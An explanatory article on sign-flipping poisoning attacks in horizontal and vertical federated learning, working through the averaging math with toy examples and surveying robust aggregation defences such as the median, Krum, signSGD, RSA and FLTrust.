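# Sign-flipping attacks on federated training and their effect on vertical federated learning

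## Federated training with data split by rows or by columns

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across several participants, who keep their data to themselves and exchange only computed messages. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to train models such as next-word predictors without copying everything phone users type to a data centre. Banks and hospitals later took up the idea because privacy law often stops them from pooling their records.

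Only the sender can check a message against the data used to compute it, so a dishonest participant can send something other than what honest training would produce. One of the simplest options is a sign-flipping attack, in which the participant reverses the sign of the honest message before sending it. The attack's effect on the model depends on what the messages contain, and that depends on which part of the data each participant holds.

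### Loss, gradient and one round of averaging

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights, written $w$. Given a record with features $x$ and a correct answer $y$ (the label), the loss $\ell(x, y; w)$ measures how wrong the model's prediction is. Training looks for weights that make the average loss over all $n$ records small:

$$f(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; w)$$

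The gradient $\nabla f(w)$ is a list of slopes, one per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla f(w)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For a model with a single weight $w$ and the loss $(w-3)^2$, the slope at $w = 1$ is $-4$, so a step with $\eta = 0.1$ takes the weight to 1.4, and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. Real networks have millions of weights or more, and each step usually uses a small random batch of records, but the rule is the same. The minus sign is essential because a step in the direction of the slope makes the loss rise.

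McMahan and colleagues spread this procedure over many devices with an algorithm they called federated averaging. At the start of a round the server picks a random group of participants, known as clients, and broadcasts the current weights $w_t$ to them. Client $k$ runs gradient descent on its own $n_k$ records, typically for several passes, and arrives at its own weights $w^k$. The difference $u_k = w^k - w_t$ is its update. The server adds the weighted average of the updates to the model:

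$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} u_k$$

where $n$ now counts the records of all clients in the round. Suppose a client with 300 records wants to raise some weight by 0.4 and a client with 100 records wants to lower it by 0.2. The weight moves by $0.75 \times 0.4 - 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.25$.

If every client takes one step on all its data, the result is exactly the step that a central computer holding all the records would have taken. With more local steps the match is only approximate, but training needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication in McMahan and colleagues' experiments.

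Simple averaging includes every client's update without checking whether it is honest. McMahan and colleagues put clients that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their paper. Ten years later, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, compared fourteen federated platforms and found that most still rely on simple averaging. Checking updates is also difficult because clients' data is usually heterogeneous, meaning that one phone's records follow a different distribution from another's. Honest updates therefore differ from one another, and an unusual update may come from an honest client with unusual data.

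### One table, two cuts

Suppose a lender wants to predict which customers will default on a loan. The figures here are invented.

| Customer | Income (thousands) | Missed loan payments | Monthly phone bill | Late phone bills | Defaulted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 41 | 0 | 25 | 0 | no |
| 102 | 28 | 3 | 60 | 2 | yes |
| 103 | 65 | 0 | 40 | 1 | no |
| 104 | 33 | 1 | 55 | 4 | yes |

Cutting the table between customers 102 and 103 leaves every column in each piece. Training on data split this way is called horizontal federated learning. *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019), the survey that set out the now standard categories, gives the example of two regional banks in roughly this position, which do the same business with different people. Each bank can train a copy of the whole model on its own rows, and federated averaging works as described.

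Vertical federated learning splits the table by columns instead. The bank keeps income, missed payments and the labels, which record who defaulted, and a telecoms firm keeps the two phone columns. Neither can train the full model alone, and the telecoms firm has no labels to learn from. The participants are called parties rather than clients. The bank is the active party because it holds the labels, and the telecoms firm is a passive party because it supplies only features.

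*Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022), the main survey of the vertical setting, describes how the two settings differ in practice. Horizontal clients exchange changes to a shared model, and each ends up with a complete copy that it can use alone. Vertical parties exchange intermediate results about individual records, and each ends up with only its own part of the model, so all of them have to cooperate for every prediction. Horizontal training may involve millions of phones, while vertical training usually joins a few organisations, in practice most often two, according to *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025).

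It is less clear how much vertical federated learning is used outside research. Liu and colleagues describe a growing number of commercial projects, including a credit-risk model that the Chinese bank WeBank built with an invoice agency. Wu and colleagues later wrote that very few vertical systems had reached real use.

### One vertical training step

Before training, the parties have to match their records for the same people. They usually do this with private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that finds the customer numbers they have in common without exposing the rest. Each party still learns which customers it shares with the other.

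Exact matching may be rare. Wu and colleagues treated databases extracted from Wikidata as if each belonged to a separate party, and only 0.2% of the potentially useful pairs matched in full. That figure is a poor guide for a bank and a telecoms firm, because they hold customer files and can often match people by phone number.

Once the records are aligned, a training step goes as follows. The sequence is essentially the two-party one in *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2022), with toy numbers added.

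1. The bank chooses a batch of customer numbers and sends it to the telecoms firm. Let the batch be customer 102 alone.
2. Each party feeds its own features into its bottom model. The telecoms firm's bottom model is a single weight, $\theta = 0.1$, which multiplies the number of late phone bills, 2. The result, 0.2, is the firm's embedding of this customer, and the firm sends it to the bank. The bank's own bottom model produces 0.3.
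3. The bank puts both embeddings into the top model, which here simply adds them and predicts 0.5. The customer did default, so the label is 1 and the squared loss is 0.25.
4. The bank works out how the loss would change with each embedding. The slope is $2(0.5 - 1) = -1$. The bank updates its own bottom model and sends the $-1$ to the telecoms firm.
5. The firm multiplies $-1$ by 2, the rate at which its embedding changes with $\theta$, and gets a gradient of $-2$ for its weight. With $\eta = 0.05$, $\theta$ rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

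Next time the firm will send 0.4 for this customer, and the prediction will be nearer 1. In general, party $k$ computes

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_k} = \sum_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_{i,k}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{i,k}}{\partial \theta_k}$$

where $h_{i,k}$ is its embedding of record $i$. The first factor comes from the active party and the second from party $k$ itself. Neither side can complete the calculation without a number that it has to take on trust from the other.

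In practice, the embeddings are vectors and the bottom models are usually neural networks. The top model may be a fixed rule, like the addition above, or a small network trained along with the bottom models. When it is a trained network, the bottom models extract features and the top model maps them to labels. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) supports this division of labour with experiments and theory.

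The bank sees the labels, the top model, the predictions and every party's embeddings, but no phone records. The telecoms firm sees its own features and bottom model, the customer numbers in each batch, and the gradient for its own embedding. It doesn't see the labels, the top model or anyone else's embeddings. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that it may not even know what the model is for.

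The returned gradients can still reveal the labels. In the toy example, the gradient was negative. With predictions between 0 and 1, that happens only when the label is 1, so the telecoms firm learns that customer 102 defaulted. Liu and colleagues report that this kind of inference can reach 100% accuracy when the top model is a fixed function. Inference is harder, but still possible, when the top model is trained.

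Parties can encrypt the embeddings and gradients they exchange to protect privacy. Encryption does not stop a party from sending a false embedding, because the computation runs the same way whether the encrypted embedding is true or false.

### What an attacker wants, controls and knows

*CoSIFL* (2025) formalises untargeted poisoning as an attack that aims to make the model's accuracy on the whole task as low as possible. Plain sign flipping is an attack of this kind. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until an input carries a trigger that the attacker chose. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a maker of wearable devices that gets an insurer's model to approve an ineligible applicant. A backdoor is useful only while overall accuracy stays high. Untargeted poisoning is harder to hide because it lowers the accuracy that operators monitor.

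Terms vary between papers. Liu and colleagues, for instance, file general damage under "non-targeted backdoor attacks".

An attacker can corrupt its own training data and then follow the protocol, or it can train honestly and corrupt the message it sends. In a horizontal system, that message is an update. In a vertical system, a passive party sends embeddings, which it can corrupt both during training and when the model is in use. Most work on damaging vertical models assumes the attacker is a passive party, since an active party that wants a wrong prediction can output one directly. But an active party may still attack to steal data. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *URVFL* that it can steal the passive parties' private features by sending false gradients that steer their bottom models into revealing them.

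Security researchers call an attacker "honest-but-curious" if it follows the protocol but tries to learn information it should not have, and "malicious" if it breaks the protocol. Of the 22 cryptographic schemes for vertical learning that Liu and colleagues tabulate, 21 assume honest-but-curious attackers. Those 21 schemes were not designed to handle a participant that flips the sign of its messages.

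A participant that may send anything at all, through malice or malfunction, is usually called "Byzantine". The term goes back to *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which discusses computer systems in which faulty components give conflicting information to different parts of the system. The paper compares the components to generals of the Byzantine army who surround a city and have to agree on a plan by messenger, while some of them may be traitors. In federated learning, many authors, including Chen and colleagues, use "Byzantine attack" more narrowly to mean untargeted poisoning.

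Attacks also differ in how much the attacker has to know. A horizontal client always has the current model and its own data. Some published attacks also need the honest clients' updates. Chen and colleagues consider this impractical because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest client and might miss its own upload deadline.

In vertical systems, researchers disagree about how much an attacker would know about the labels. *HASSLE* (He and Chang, 2025) assumes that its backdoor attacker knows the number of classes and the identity of one record with the label it wants, which it might obtain by phishing or by paying a customer of both companies. Zhao and colleagues reply that a passive party would often not know what the classes are, let alone have an example of one. Plain sign flipping requires neither labels nor access to anyone else's data, because the attacker just computes its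 own honest message and multiplies it by a negative number.

### Three attacks with similar names

Sign flipping is easy to confuse with two other attacks, the first of which is label flipping. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) defines both sign flipping and label flipping. A sign-flipping client trains normally, then inverts the sign of every element of its update before sending it. A label-flipping client changes the labels in its training data, then trains and reports according to the protocol. In the paper's version of label flipping, with $C$ classes numbered from 0, class $c$ becomes class $C - c - 1$, so for the ten digits, 0 becomes 9 and 3 becomes 6.

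Bit flipping instead happens in the memory where a model is stored. A standard 32-bit number has one bit for its sign, and changing that bit turns a weight of 0.8 into −0.8. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) flipped two well-chosen sign bits in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and cut its accuracy by 99.8%. The choice of bits mattered, because in many of the networks they tested, flipping up to 100,000 sign bits at random caused no consistent loss of accuracy.

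Their attacker needs write access to the stored weights, for instance through malicious software or by inducing a hardware fault. A sign-flipping participant needs only its ordinary role in training, and it reverses a whole message rather than a few critical weights. Papers do not always distinguish the two attacks. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) lists reversed gradients and then an attack on a network's sign bits among untargeted attacks on federated learning, without noting the difference.

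## Reversed updates and the failure of averaging, 2017–2019

Early work on false messages dealt with data centres rather than phones. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) considers one server and $n$ worker machines, each of which sends one gradient per round, computed on a random sample of the data. Some workers may be Byzantine. The conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs, network delays, biased local data and deliberate attack among the possible causes of Byzantine behaviour.

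### Why one bad worker is enough

Suppose the server combines the workers' vectors $V_1, \dots, V_n$ by a fixed linear rule:

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i V_i$$

where none of the $\lambda_i$ is zero. Plain averaging sets every $\lambda_i$ to $1/n$, and federated averaging sets each one to the client's share of the records. Blanchard and colleagues proved that under any such rule a single Byzantine worker can make $F$ equal any vector $U$ it likes. The proof takes one line. Let worker $n$ be the Byzantine one, and let it send

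$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\right)$$

When the server multiplies this by $\lambda_n$ and adds the honest terms, the honest terms cancel and $U$ remains. For example, suppose the server takes a plain average of three workers' updates, and the two honest workers send 0.4 and 0.6. The third can make the average −1 by sending −4.

Choosing different $\lambda_i$ does not help, because a Byzantine worker with a small $\lambda_n$ can send a larger vector. The server could set $\lambda_n$ to zero, but it would first have to identify the Byzantine worker. Any rule that withstands even one such worker therefore has to be nonlinear. Blanchard and colleagues proposed one such rule, Krum, which picks a single vector close to many of the others.

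The lemma assumes an attacker that knows what all the other workers are sending and can send a vector of any length, since it needs both to produce $U$ exactly. Blanchard and colleagues deliberately allow both because they want guarantees that hold in the worst case. The attacks researchers tested later relax these assumptions to different degrees.

### The omniscient attack

*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) kept both assumptions. In its "omniscient attack", the attackers know every correct gradient and send the sum of these gradients multiplied by a large negative number, to push training far in the wrong direction.

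The experiment used 20 workers to train a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images. The attack replaced six of the 20 gradients with the negative sum of the correct ones, multiplied by $10^{20}$. Averaging failed under this attack. If the 14 honest gradients all equal $g$, the average is about $-4.2 \times 10^{20} g$, which is enough to wreck the model in one round.

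This is weak evidence about reversal itself, because almost any vector that large would make averaging fail. Averaging also failed when the six workers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200, which have no preferred direction. A server that checked the length of each message would catch either attack. Xie and colleagues consider the omniscient attack hard to carry out in reality, since an attacker would rarely see everyone else's gradients.

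Their appendix contains a subtler case. One worker sends $-g$ minus the sum of the other workers' vectors, where $g$ is the true gradient. The average is then $-g/n$, which moves the model in exactly the wrong direction. Blanchard and colleagues had required that the combined vector have a positive inner product with the true gradient, so that a small step against the combined vector lowers the loss. Here the inner product is negative, so the loss rises, although no single step looks large.

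### A negative multiple of the honest message

*RSA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018), a paper on training with heterogeneous data, precisely defines the term "sign-flipping attacks". A Byzantine worker computes the true value $\hat v$ that it ought to send, then sends $\sigma \hat v$ instead, where $\sigma$ is a negative constant. In the notation used here, $\sigma = -s$, where $s$ is the multiplier.

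Li, Xu and colleagues set $s = 4$ and let 4 and then 8 of 20 workers attack. Plain averaging failed in both cases, though it had worked when attackers sent the number 100 in every position. The results differed because the model was softmax regression, which scores each class with a weighted sum of the pixels. Adding the same amount to every weight raises all the scores equally and leaves the prediction unchanged, whereas reversed gradients change the scores by different amounts.

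It is easy to work out why 4 attackers suffice. Assume that every honest message is the same gradient $g$. Then $n - f$ workers send $g$, the $f$ attackers send $-sg$, and the average is

$$\frac{(n-f)\,g - f s\, g}{n} = g\left(1 - \frac{f(1+s)}{n}\right)$$

Each attacker does two kinds of damage, which is where the $1+s$ comes from: it withholds one honest gradient and adds $s$ reversed ones. The average vanishes when

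$$\frac{f}{n} = \frac{1}{1+s}$$

Training still reduces the loss below that share of attackers, though more slowly, but the loss rises once the share is exceeded. For $n = 20$ and $s = 4$ the threshold is 4 attackers, so the model stops learning in the smaller of the two tests. With 8 attackers the factor is $1 - 8 \times 5/20 = -1$, and the server takes a full-sized step in the wrong direction every round.

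A single attacker needs $s = n - 1$ to stop training, which is 19 when there are 20 workers. Li, Xu and colleagues mention this case separately, as a worker that sends minus the sum of all the others' gradients. Their server also adds a regularisation term that penalises large weights. This term still acts when the gradients cancel, so the model converges to an incorrect value.

If attackers reverse their updates without enlarging them ($s = 1$), half of the workers have to attack to reduce the average to zero, and one attacker among 20 workers shrinks it by only a tenth. The lemma's claim that one Byzantine worker can set the average to anything therefore depends on that worker being able to send an update with a very large norm. Once the server caps the norm of the updates it accepts, the number of attackers starts to matter.

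*MANDERA* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), which presents a method for detecting malicious clients, includes the same threshold. It defines sign flipping as sending $-r$ times the mean of the honest messages. When $r$ equals the number of honest clients divided by the number of malicious ones, the messages sum to zero, which the paper calls a zero-gradient attack. With 16 honest clients and 4 malicious ones, $r = 4$, as above. The cancellation is exact even when honest messages differ, because the attackers reverse the honest mean itself, but they have to know that mean.

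### Fifty rounds on a simple loss

The effect over many rounds is easiest to see on a model with a single weight $w$ and loss $w^2/2$. The gradient is $w$, and the loss is lowest at $w = 0$. Training starts at $w = 1$ with a learning rate of 0.1. If the average is $c$ times the true gradient, each round multiplies $w$ by $1 - 0.1c$.

| 20 clients, of which | Average | $w$ after 50 rounds | Loss |
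|---|---|---|---|
| none attack | $g$ | 0.005 | 0.00001 |
| 4 attack with $s = 1$ | $0.6g$ | 0.045 | 0.001 |
| 4 attack with $s = 4$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 attack with $s = 4$ | $-g$ | 117 | 6,890 |

In the second row, the attack only slows training. $w$ takes about 85 rounds to get where honest training would have taken it in 50, and raising the server's learning rate by two thirds would cancel the effect. In the last row, $w$ grows by 10% a round for as long as training continues. A real classifier doesn't diverge along a parabola like this, but its accuracy falls to chance, about 10% for ten classes.

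### Weights, noise and data that differ

Federated averaging weights each client by its number of records, so the share $f/n$ in the formula becomes $p$, the attackers' share of the total weight. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, proved a version of this for linear regression. They treat an attack as a disturbance $\psi$ added to the honest update and show that the expected shift in the model is proportional to $p$. One client with 300 of 400 records can thus reverse training by flipping the sign of its update, without enlarging it, since $1 - 0.75 \times 2 = -0.5$. If the server does not verify how many records clients hold, an attacker can also raise $p$ by overstating its count.

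By the same theorem, random noise that is independent of the data and has zero mean does not shift the expected model, because its effects average out across rounds. Flipping an update adds a disturbance of $-(1+s)$ times the honest update, which pushes against learning in every round. In simulations by Li, Cheng and colleagues, sign flipping did more damage than random noise when the attackers had equal weight.

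The assumption that all honest messages equal $g$ is the weakest part of the formula. A sign-flipping client reverses its *own* gradient, computed on its own records. With one gradient per round, the server is in effect running gradient descent on

$$(1-p)\,L_H - p s\, L_A$$

where $L_H$ is the average loss on the honest clients' records and $L_A$ the average loss on the attackers' records. If the two sets of records are alike, this is the earlier formula again. If they are not, the model can do well on one set while getting worse and worse on the other. At $p = 0.2$ and $s = 4$, supposedly the point where learning stops, the server would be pursuing $0.8(L_H - L_A)$, which stands still only if the two losses have the same gradient.

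Experiments suggest that the similarity of clients' data matters a great deal. In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) had 5 of 20 clients flip the sign of a single gradient each round, with $s = 1$. The formula gives an average of $0.5g$, so the attack was well short of the threshold. When the clients held similar data, accuracy on MNIST fell only from 97.1% to 95.2%. When the data was strongly heterogeneous, with each client missing some classes, it fell from 96.7% to 18.2%.

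Another attack reversed the honest mean with a multiplier of 0.5, which gives $0.625g$ whatever data the clients hold. Accuracy on the heterogeneous data stayed at 95.4%. The difference between 0.5 and 0.625 is far too small to explain the gap between 18.2% and 95.4%. More likely, the sign-flipping clients were reversing gradients from unusual data, and the honest clients could not cancel them. With a multiplier of 100, the formula gives $-24.25g$, and accuracy was close to random guessing on both kinds of data.

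The formula is not exact even when clients have similar data. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, the flipped gradients cut accuracy from 82.4% to 57.6% even though the clients' data had the same distribution, while the reversed honest mean left it at 81.2%. Random sampling probably explains some of the difference. Five flipped gradients remove half of the shared signal from the average but none of the random variation between batches, so each step becomes noisier relative to its length.

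### Three attacks under one name

"Flip the sign" has only one natural meaning when each client sends one gradient per round. In federated averaging, clients take many training steps before sending an update, and papers use the term in three different ways.

**Negating the finished update.** The client trains honestly and sends its update with the sign reversed. Li, Cheng and colleagues do this without changing the update's length, so defences that check only for long updates don't detect it. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) defines the attack with the same multiplier of 1, while *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) uses 4. The formula above applies with the update in place of the gradient.

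Under federated averaging, Li, Ngai and Voigt use "sign flipping" to mean that a malicious client adds the gradient at each local step, where an honest client would subtract it, and then sends the resulting change.

On the loss $w^2/2$, with a learning rate of 0.1 and ten local steps, an honest client moves from $w$ to $0.9^{10}w \approx 0.35w$. Its update is $-0.65w$, so an attacker who flips the sign sends $0.65w$. An attacker who instead runs gradient ascent moves from $w$ to $1.1^{10}w \approx 2.59w$ and sends $1.59w$. This update is about 2.4 times as long, even without deliberate scaling, because gradients shrink during descent and grow during ascent.

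This difference can determine whether the model learns. If 6 of 20 clients negate their updates, $w$ still shrinks by 26% a round, but it grows by 2% if those clients run gradient ascent instead.

With more local steps the two attacks drift further apart. After 50 steps the honest update is $-0.995w$, since there is hardly any distance left to cover, while the climbing client sends about $116w$. One such client among 20 would overwhelm the other 19 on this loss. Real networks have more complicated losses, but the measurements by Li, Ngai and Voigt point the same way. They compared one gradient per round with 50 local steps, with 5 of 20 clients attacking, similar data across clients and plain averaging in both:

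| Data | Steps per round | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| MNIST | 50 | 98.1% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 82.4% | 57.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 80.2% | 10.0% |

The runs with 50 steps also had a tenth as many rounds, but honest training reached about the same accuracy in both settings, so the compounding climb is probably the cause.

In the weight-negation version of the attack, the client trains honestly but reverses the sign of every weight in the model it sends back. *FedSV* (Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut, 2025) describes sign flipping as "switching the sign of the weights". The ambiguity between gradients and weights goes back to *RSA*, whose definition covers both gradients and "local iterates" (a worker's current weights).

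If all clients arrive at the same weights $v$ and $f$ of them send $-v$, the average is

$$v\left(1 - \frac{2f}{n}\right)$$

Negating the weights pulls the model towards zero, whichever direction training was going. This helps when the loss is $w^2/2$, because the best value is zero, but it does harm when the loss is $(w-3)^2/2$ and the best value is 3. With ten local steps and 4 of 20 clients attacking, the model then settles near 1.48 instead of reaching 3. If the same 4 clients had negated their updates with $s = 1$, the model would have reached 3, but more slowly. If half the clients negate their weights, the server starts every round from a model of zeros.

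Otmani and colleagues write that the attack is hard for some defences to detect because it doesn't change the magnitude of the weights. They cite Li, Cheng and colleagues for this, but the earlier argument was about updates. If a client sends $-v$ when the current model is $w$, its update is $-v - w$. Late in training, when $v$ is close to $w$, that is about $-2w$, while honest clients' updates are close to zero. A server that compares the lengths of whole models would find nothing unusual, but one that compares updates would find a very large outlier.

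### Reading results side by side

These choices make it risky to compare accuracy figures across papers, even when the attack name and number of attackers are the same. The last column below follows from the formulas above, assuming that honest clients agree.

| Work | What the attacker reverses | Multiplier | Share of attackers that cancels the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Xu and colleagues | Gradient or current weights | 4 | 20% |
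| Li, Cheng and colleagues | Finished update | 1 | 50% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Mean of the honest messages | $r$, any positive number | $1/(1+r)$ |
| *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* | Local gradient | 1 | 50% |
| Li, Ngai and Voigt | Gradient at every local step | 1 at each step | 50% with one step, falling as steps are added; under 1% on the simple loss with 50 |
| Otmani and colleagues | Weights | 1 | 50%, which leaves a model of zeros |
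| *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* | Finished update | 4 | 20% |

Li, Cheng and colleagues tested 30 attackers among 100 clients, and Li, Xu and colleagues tested 4 among 20. By the formula, the second attack is stronger, even though only 20% of clients are attackers rather than 30%, because it reduces the average to zero while the first leaves it at $0.4g$. A defence that copes with the 30% may therefore have faced an easier attack.

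The same attack can also have different names. Zhu and colleagues use "sign flipping" for sending a negative multiple of the honest mean, while Li, Ngai and Voigt call this "inner product manipulation" and treat sign flipping as a separate attack. In Li, Ngai and Voigt's heterogeneous MNIST runs with one gradient per round, sign flipping reduced accuracy to 18.2%, while inner product manipulation had almost no effect until its multiplier rose to 100.

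## Aggregation rules built to withstand reversal, 2017–2026

A single attacker who can scale its update without limit can defeat any fixed weighted sum of updates. Robust aggregation therefore borrows long-established statistical methods, such as the median, that can summarise a list containing a few extreme values. Researchers proposed most of the standard rules in 2017 and 2018. Most of these rules work against plain sign flipping when clients hold similar data, but they are much less effective when the data differs between clients.

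### Seven updates, two of them reversed

Suppose seven clients each report how far to move one weight. Honest training would give 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.25 and 1.4, which average 1.0. The clients with 0.75 and 1.25 are attackers who flip the sign and multiply by 4, so the server receives −5, −3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. In the table, $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ the number of attackers.

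| Rule | Output | Attackers it can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.43 | none |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.9 | $f < n/2$ |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two at each end | 0.8 | as many as it drops at each end |
| Geometric median | 0.9 | $f < n/2$ |
| Krum | 1.2 | $2f + 2 < n$ |

The coordinate-wise median sorts the values for each weight and takes the middle one. Only the order matters, so sending −5 million instead of −5 would not change the median. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the median always lies between two honest values as long as attackers supply fewer than half of the values. The attack still shifts the median slightly from 1.0, its value without the attack.

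A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Here it drops −5 and −3 at one end and the honest 1.2 and 1.4 at the other, which leaves 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. The server's operator has to choose how many to drop before knowing how many attackers there are.

Both of these rules treat each weight on its own. The geometric median works on whole vectors and finds the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

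$$\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|z - u_i\|$$

With a single weight, this is the ordinary median. With many weights, we can think of each update as pulling $z$ towards itself with the same strength at any distance. If $z$ moved far from the honest group, all the honest updates would pull it back, so a minority of attackers can't drag it far. The average minimises the total *squared* distance instead, so the pull grows with distance and one remote update can move the average anywhere.

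Krum selects one of the updates it receives. A simple rule would pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but Blanchard and colleagues show that two attackers working together can defeat it. In the example, one could send −100 and the other −15.8, the mean of all seven resulting values. The mean always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server would pick −15.8.

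Krum avoids this by scoring each update only on its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, three in this case. The update 1.2 has neighbours at 1.0, 1.4 and 0.9, so its score is $0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.17$, the lowest of the seven. The update −3 scores 31.5. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. If it averages five, they are exactly the honest ones, and it returns 1.0.

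Krum's proof also requires honest gradients to agree closely. By Blanchard and colleagues' formula, if 4 of 20 workers attack, the true gradient must be about 9.5 times as long as the typical error in one worker's estimate. Larger batches help, since the error shrinks with the square root of the batch size. But the gradient also shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so at any fixed batch size the condition eventually fails.

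### Rules that count direction and ignore size

SignSGD with majority vote discards the size of the gradients altogether. Each worker sends only the sign of each entry of its gradient $g_k$, the server holds a vote for each weight, and every weight moves by the same fixed step $\delta$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \delta \,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{sign}(g_k)\Big)$$

The method saves bandwidth because each full number is replaced by one bit. Attackers also gain nothing by enlarging their updates. In the example above, the vote is five to two for raising the weight, whatever multiplier they choose.

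Reversal still costs votes. Honest workers compute gradients on small batches and sometimes get a sign wrong. If that happens with probability $p$, a worker that inverts its signs is wrong with probability $1 - p$, and the expected margin for the correct sign is

$$(n - 2f)(1 - 2p)$$

With 20 workers and $p = 0.3$, the margin is 8 votes without attackers, 4.8 with 4 attackers and 1.6 with 8. Chance can easily overturn a margin of 1.6, so training slows well before half the workers are attackers.

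In *SignSGD with Federated Defense* (Park and Lee, 2024), the server makes use of inverted votes. It estimates each worker's error rate $p_k$ by comparing the worker's past votes with the past outcomes, then gives its next vote the weight $\ln\frac{1-p_k}{p_k}$. A worker that is wrong 30% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, while one that is wrong 70% of the time gets −0.85, so the server counts its vote in reverse. Park and Lee prove that the number of attackers then no longer affects the speed of convergence, provided that honest workers outnumber them. An attacker does better by flipping each sign with probability one half, because its error rate is then 50% and its weight is zero, so the server ignores its votes.

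Voting has a drawback even without attackers. If three clients' updates would lower a weight by 0.01 and two would raise it by 1, the vote lowers it, although raising it would probably reduce the average loss more.

RSA, the method that Li, Xu and colleagues proposed in the paper that defined sign-flipping attacks, counts direction in a different way. Each worker keeps its own weights $x_k$ and sends those to the server, which keeps a separate set, $x_0$. A penalty of $\lambda$ times the total absolute difference between $x_k$ and $x_0$ draws the two together. An honest worker takes a gradient step on its own data and a small step of fixed size towards the server's weights. The server then moves towards the workers:

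$$x_0 \leftarrow x_0 - \alpha\Big(\nabla f_0(x_0) + \lambda \sum_k \mathrm{sign}(x_0 - x_k)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $f_0$ is the regularisation term. The slope of an absolute value is +1 or −1 regardless of the value's size, so each worker can move each of the server's weights up or down by exactly $\alpha\lambda$ per round.

Li, Xu and colleagues prove that the penalty leaves the honest solution unchanged if $\lambda$ is at least as large as every entry of every honest worker's expected gradient at that solution. A small $\lambda$ is enough when workers hold similar data, because these gradients are then close to zero. They can be large when the data is heterogeneous, because the best shared model is not the best model for any one worker. But a larger $\lambda$ also gives attackers more power, since the error the theorem allows grows with $\lambda^2 f^2$. Li, Xu and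 colleagues recommend a $\lambda$ somewhat below the threshold, which gives up some agreement between workers. Their proof covers only strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum, so it does not extend to neural networks.

### Why the limit is half

Suppose the server receives four updates near −1 and three near 1. The four negative updates could come from attackers who reversed their honest updates. Alternatively, the three positive updates could come from attackers, and the other four from honest clients whose correct updates are near −1. A rule that uses only the list of updates gives the same output in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

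Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure how much harm attackers can do below that limit. They take the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest mean, divide it by the variance of the honest updates, and call the worst possible value the rule's robustness coefficient. It can be finite only if $n > 2f$, and no rule can bring it below

$$\frac{f}{n - 2f}$$

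With 20 clients, this floor is 0.33 if 4 are attackers, 2 if 8 are, and 4.5 if 9 are. With 4 attackers, the bounds place Krum's coefficient between 1.3 and 7.8, and Multi-Krum's between 1.3 and 4.4 if it averages 16 updates. This was the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, although practitioners had long preferred it to Krum.

A server can get past the limit only if it has evidence of its own. FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2021, gives it a small clean dataset, known as the root dataset. Li, Ngai and Voigt describe the procedure. In each round the server trains on the root dataset and obtains its own update $u_0$. It then computes the cosine of the angle between $u_0$ and each client's update, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one, and uses

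$$\max\big(0, \cos(u_k, u_0)\big)$$

as the client's weight in the average. An update that points against the server's own gets a weight of zero. If six of seven clients flipped their signs, the seventh would still determine the step.

*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that turns a client's update towards the server's update instead of reducing its weight. It turns an update more the further it points away from the server's. The convergence proof allows for heterogeneous data and relaxes the usual limit on the share of attackers.

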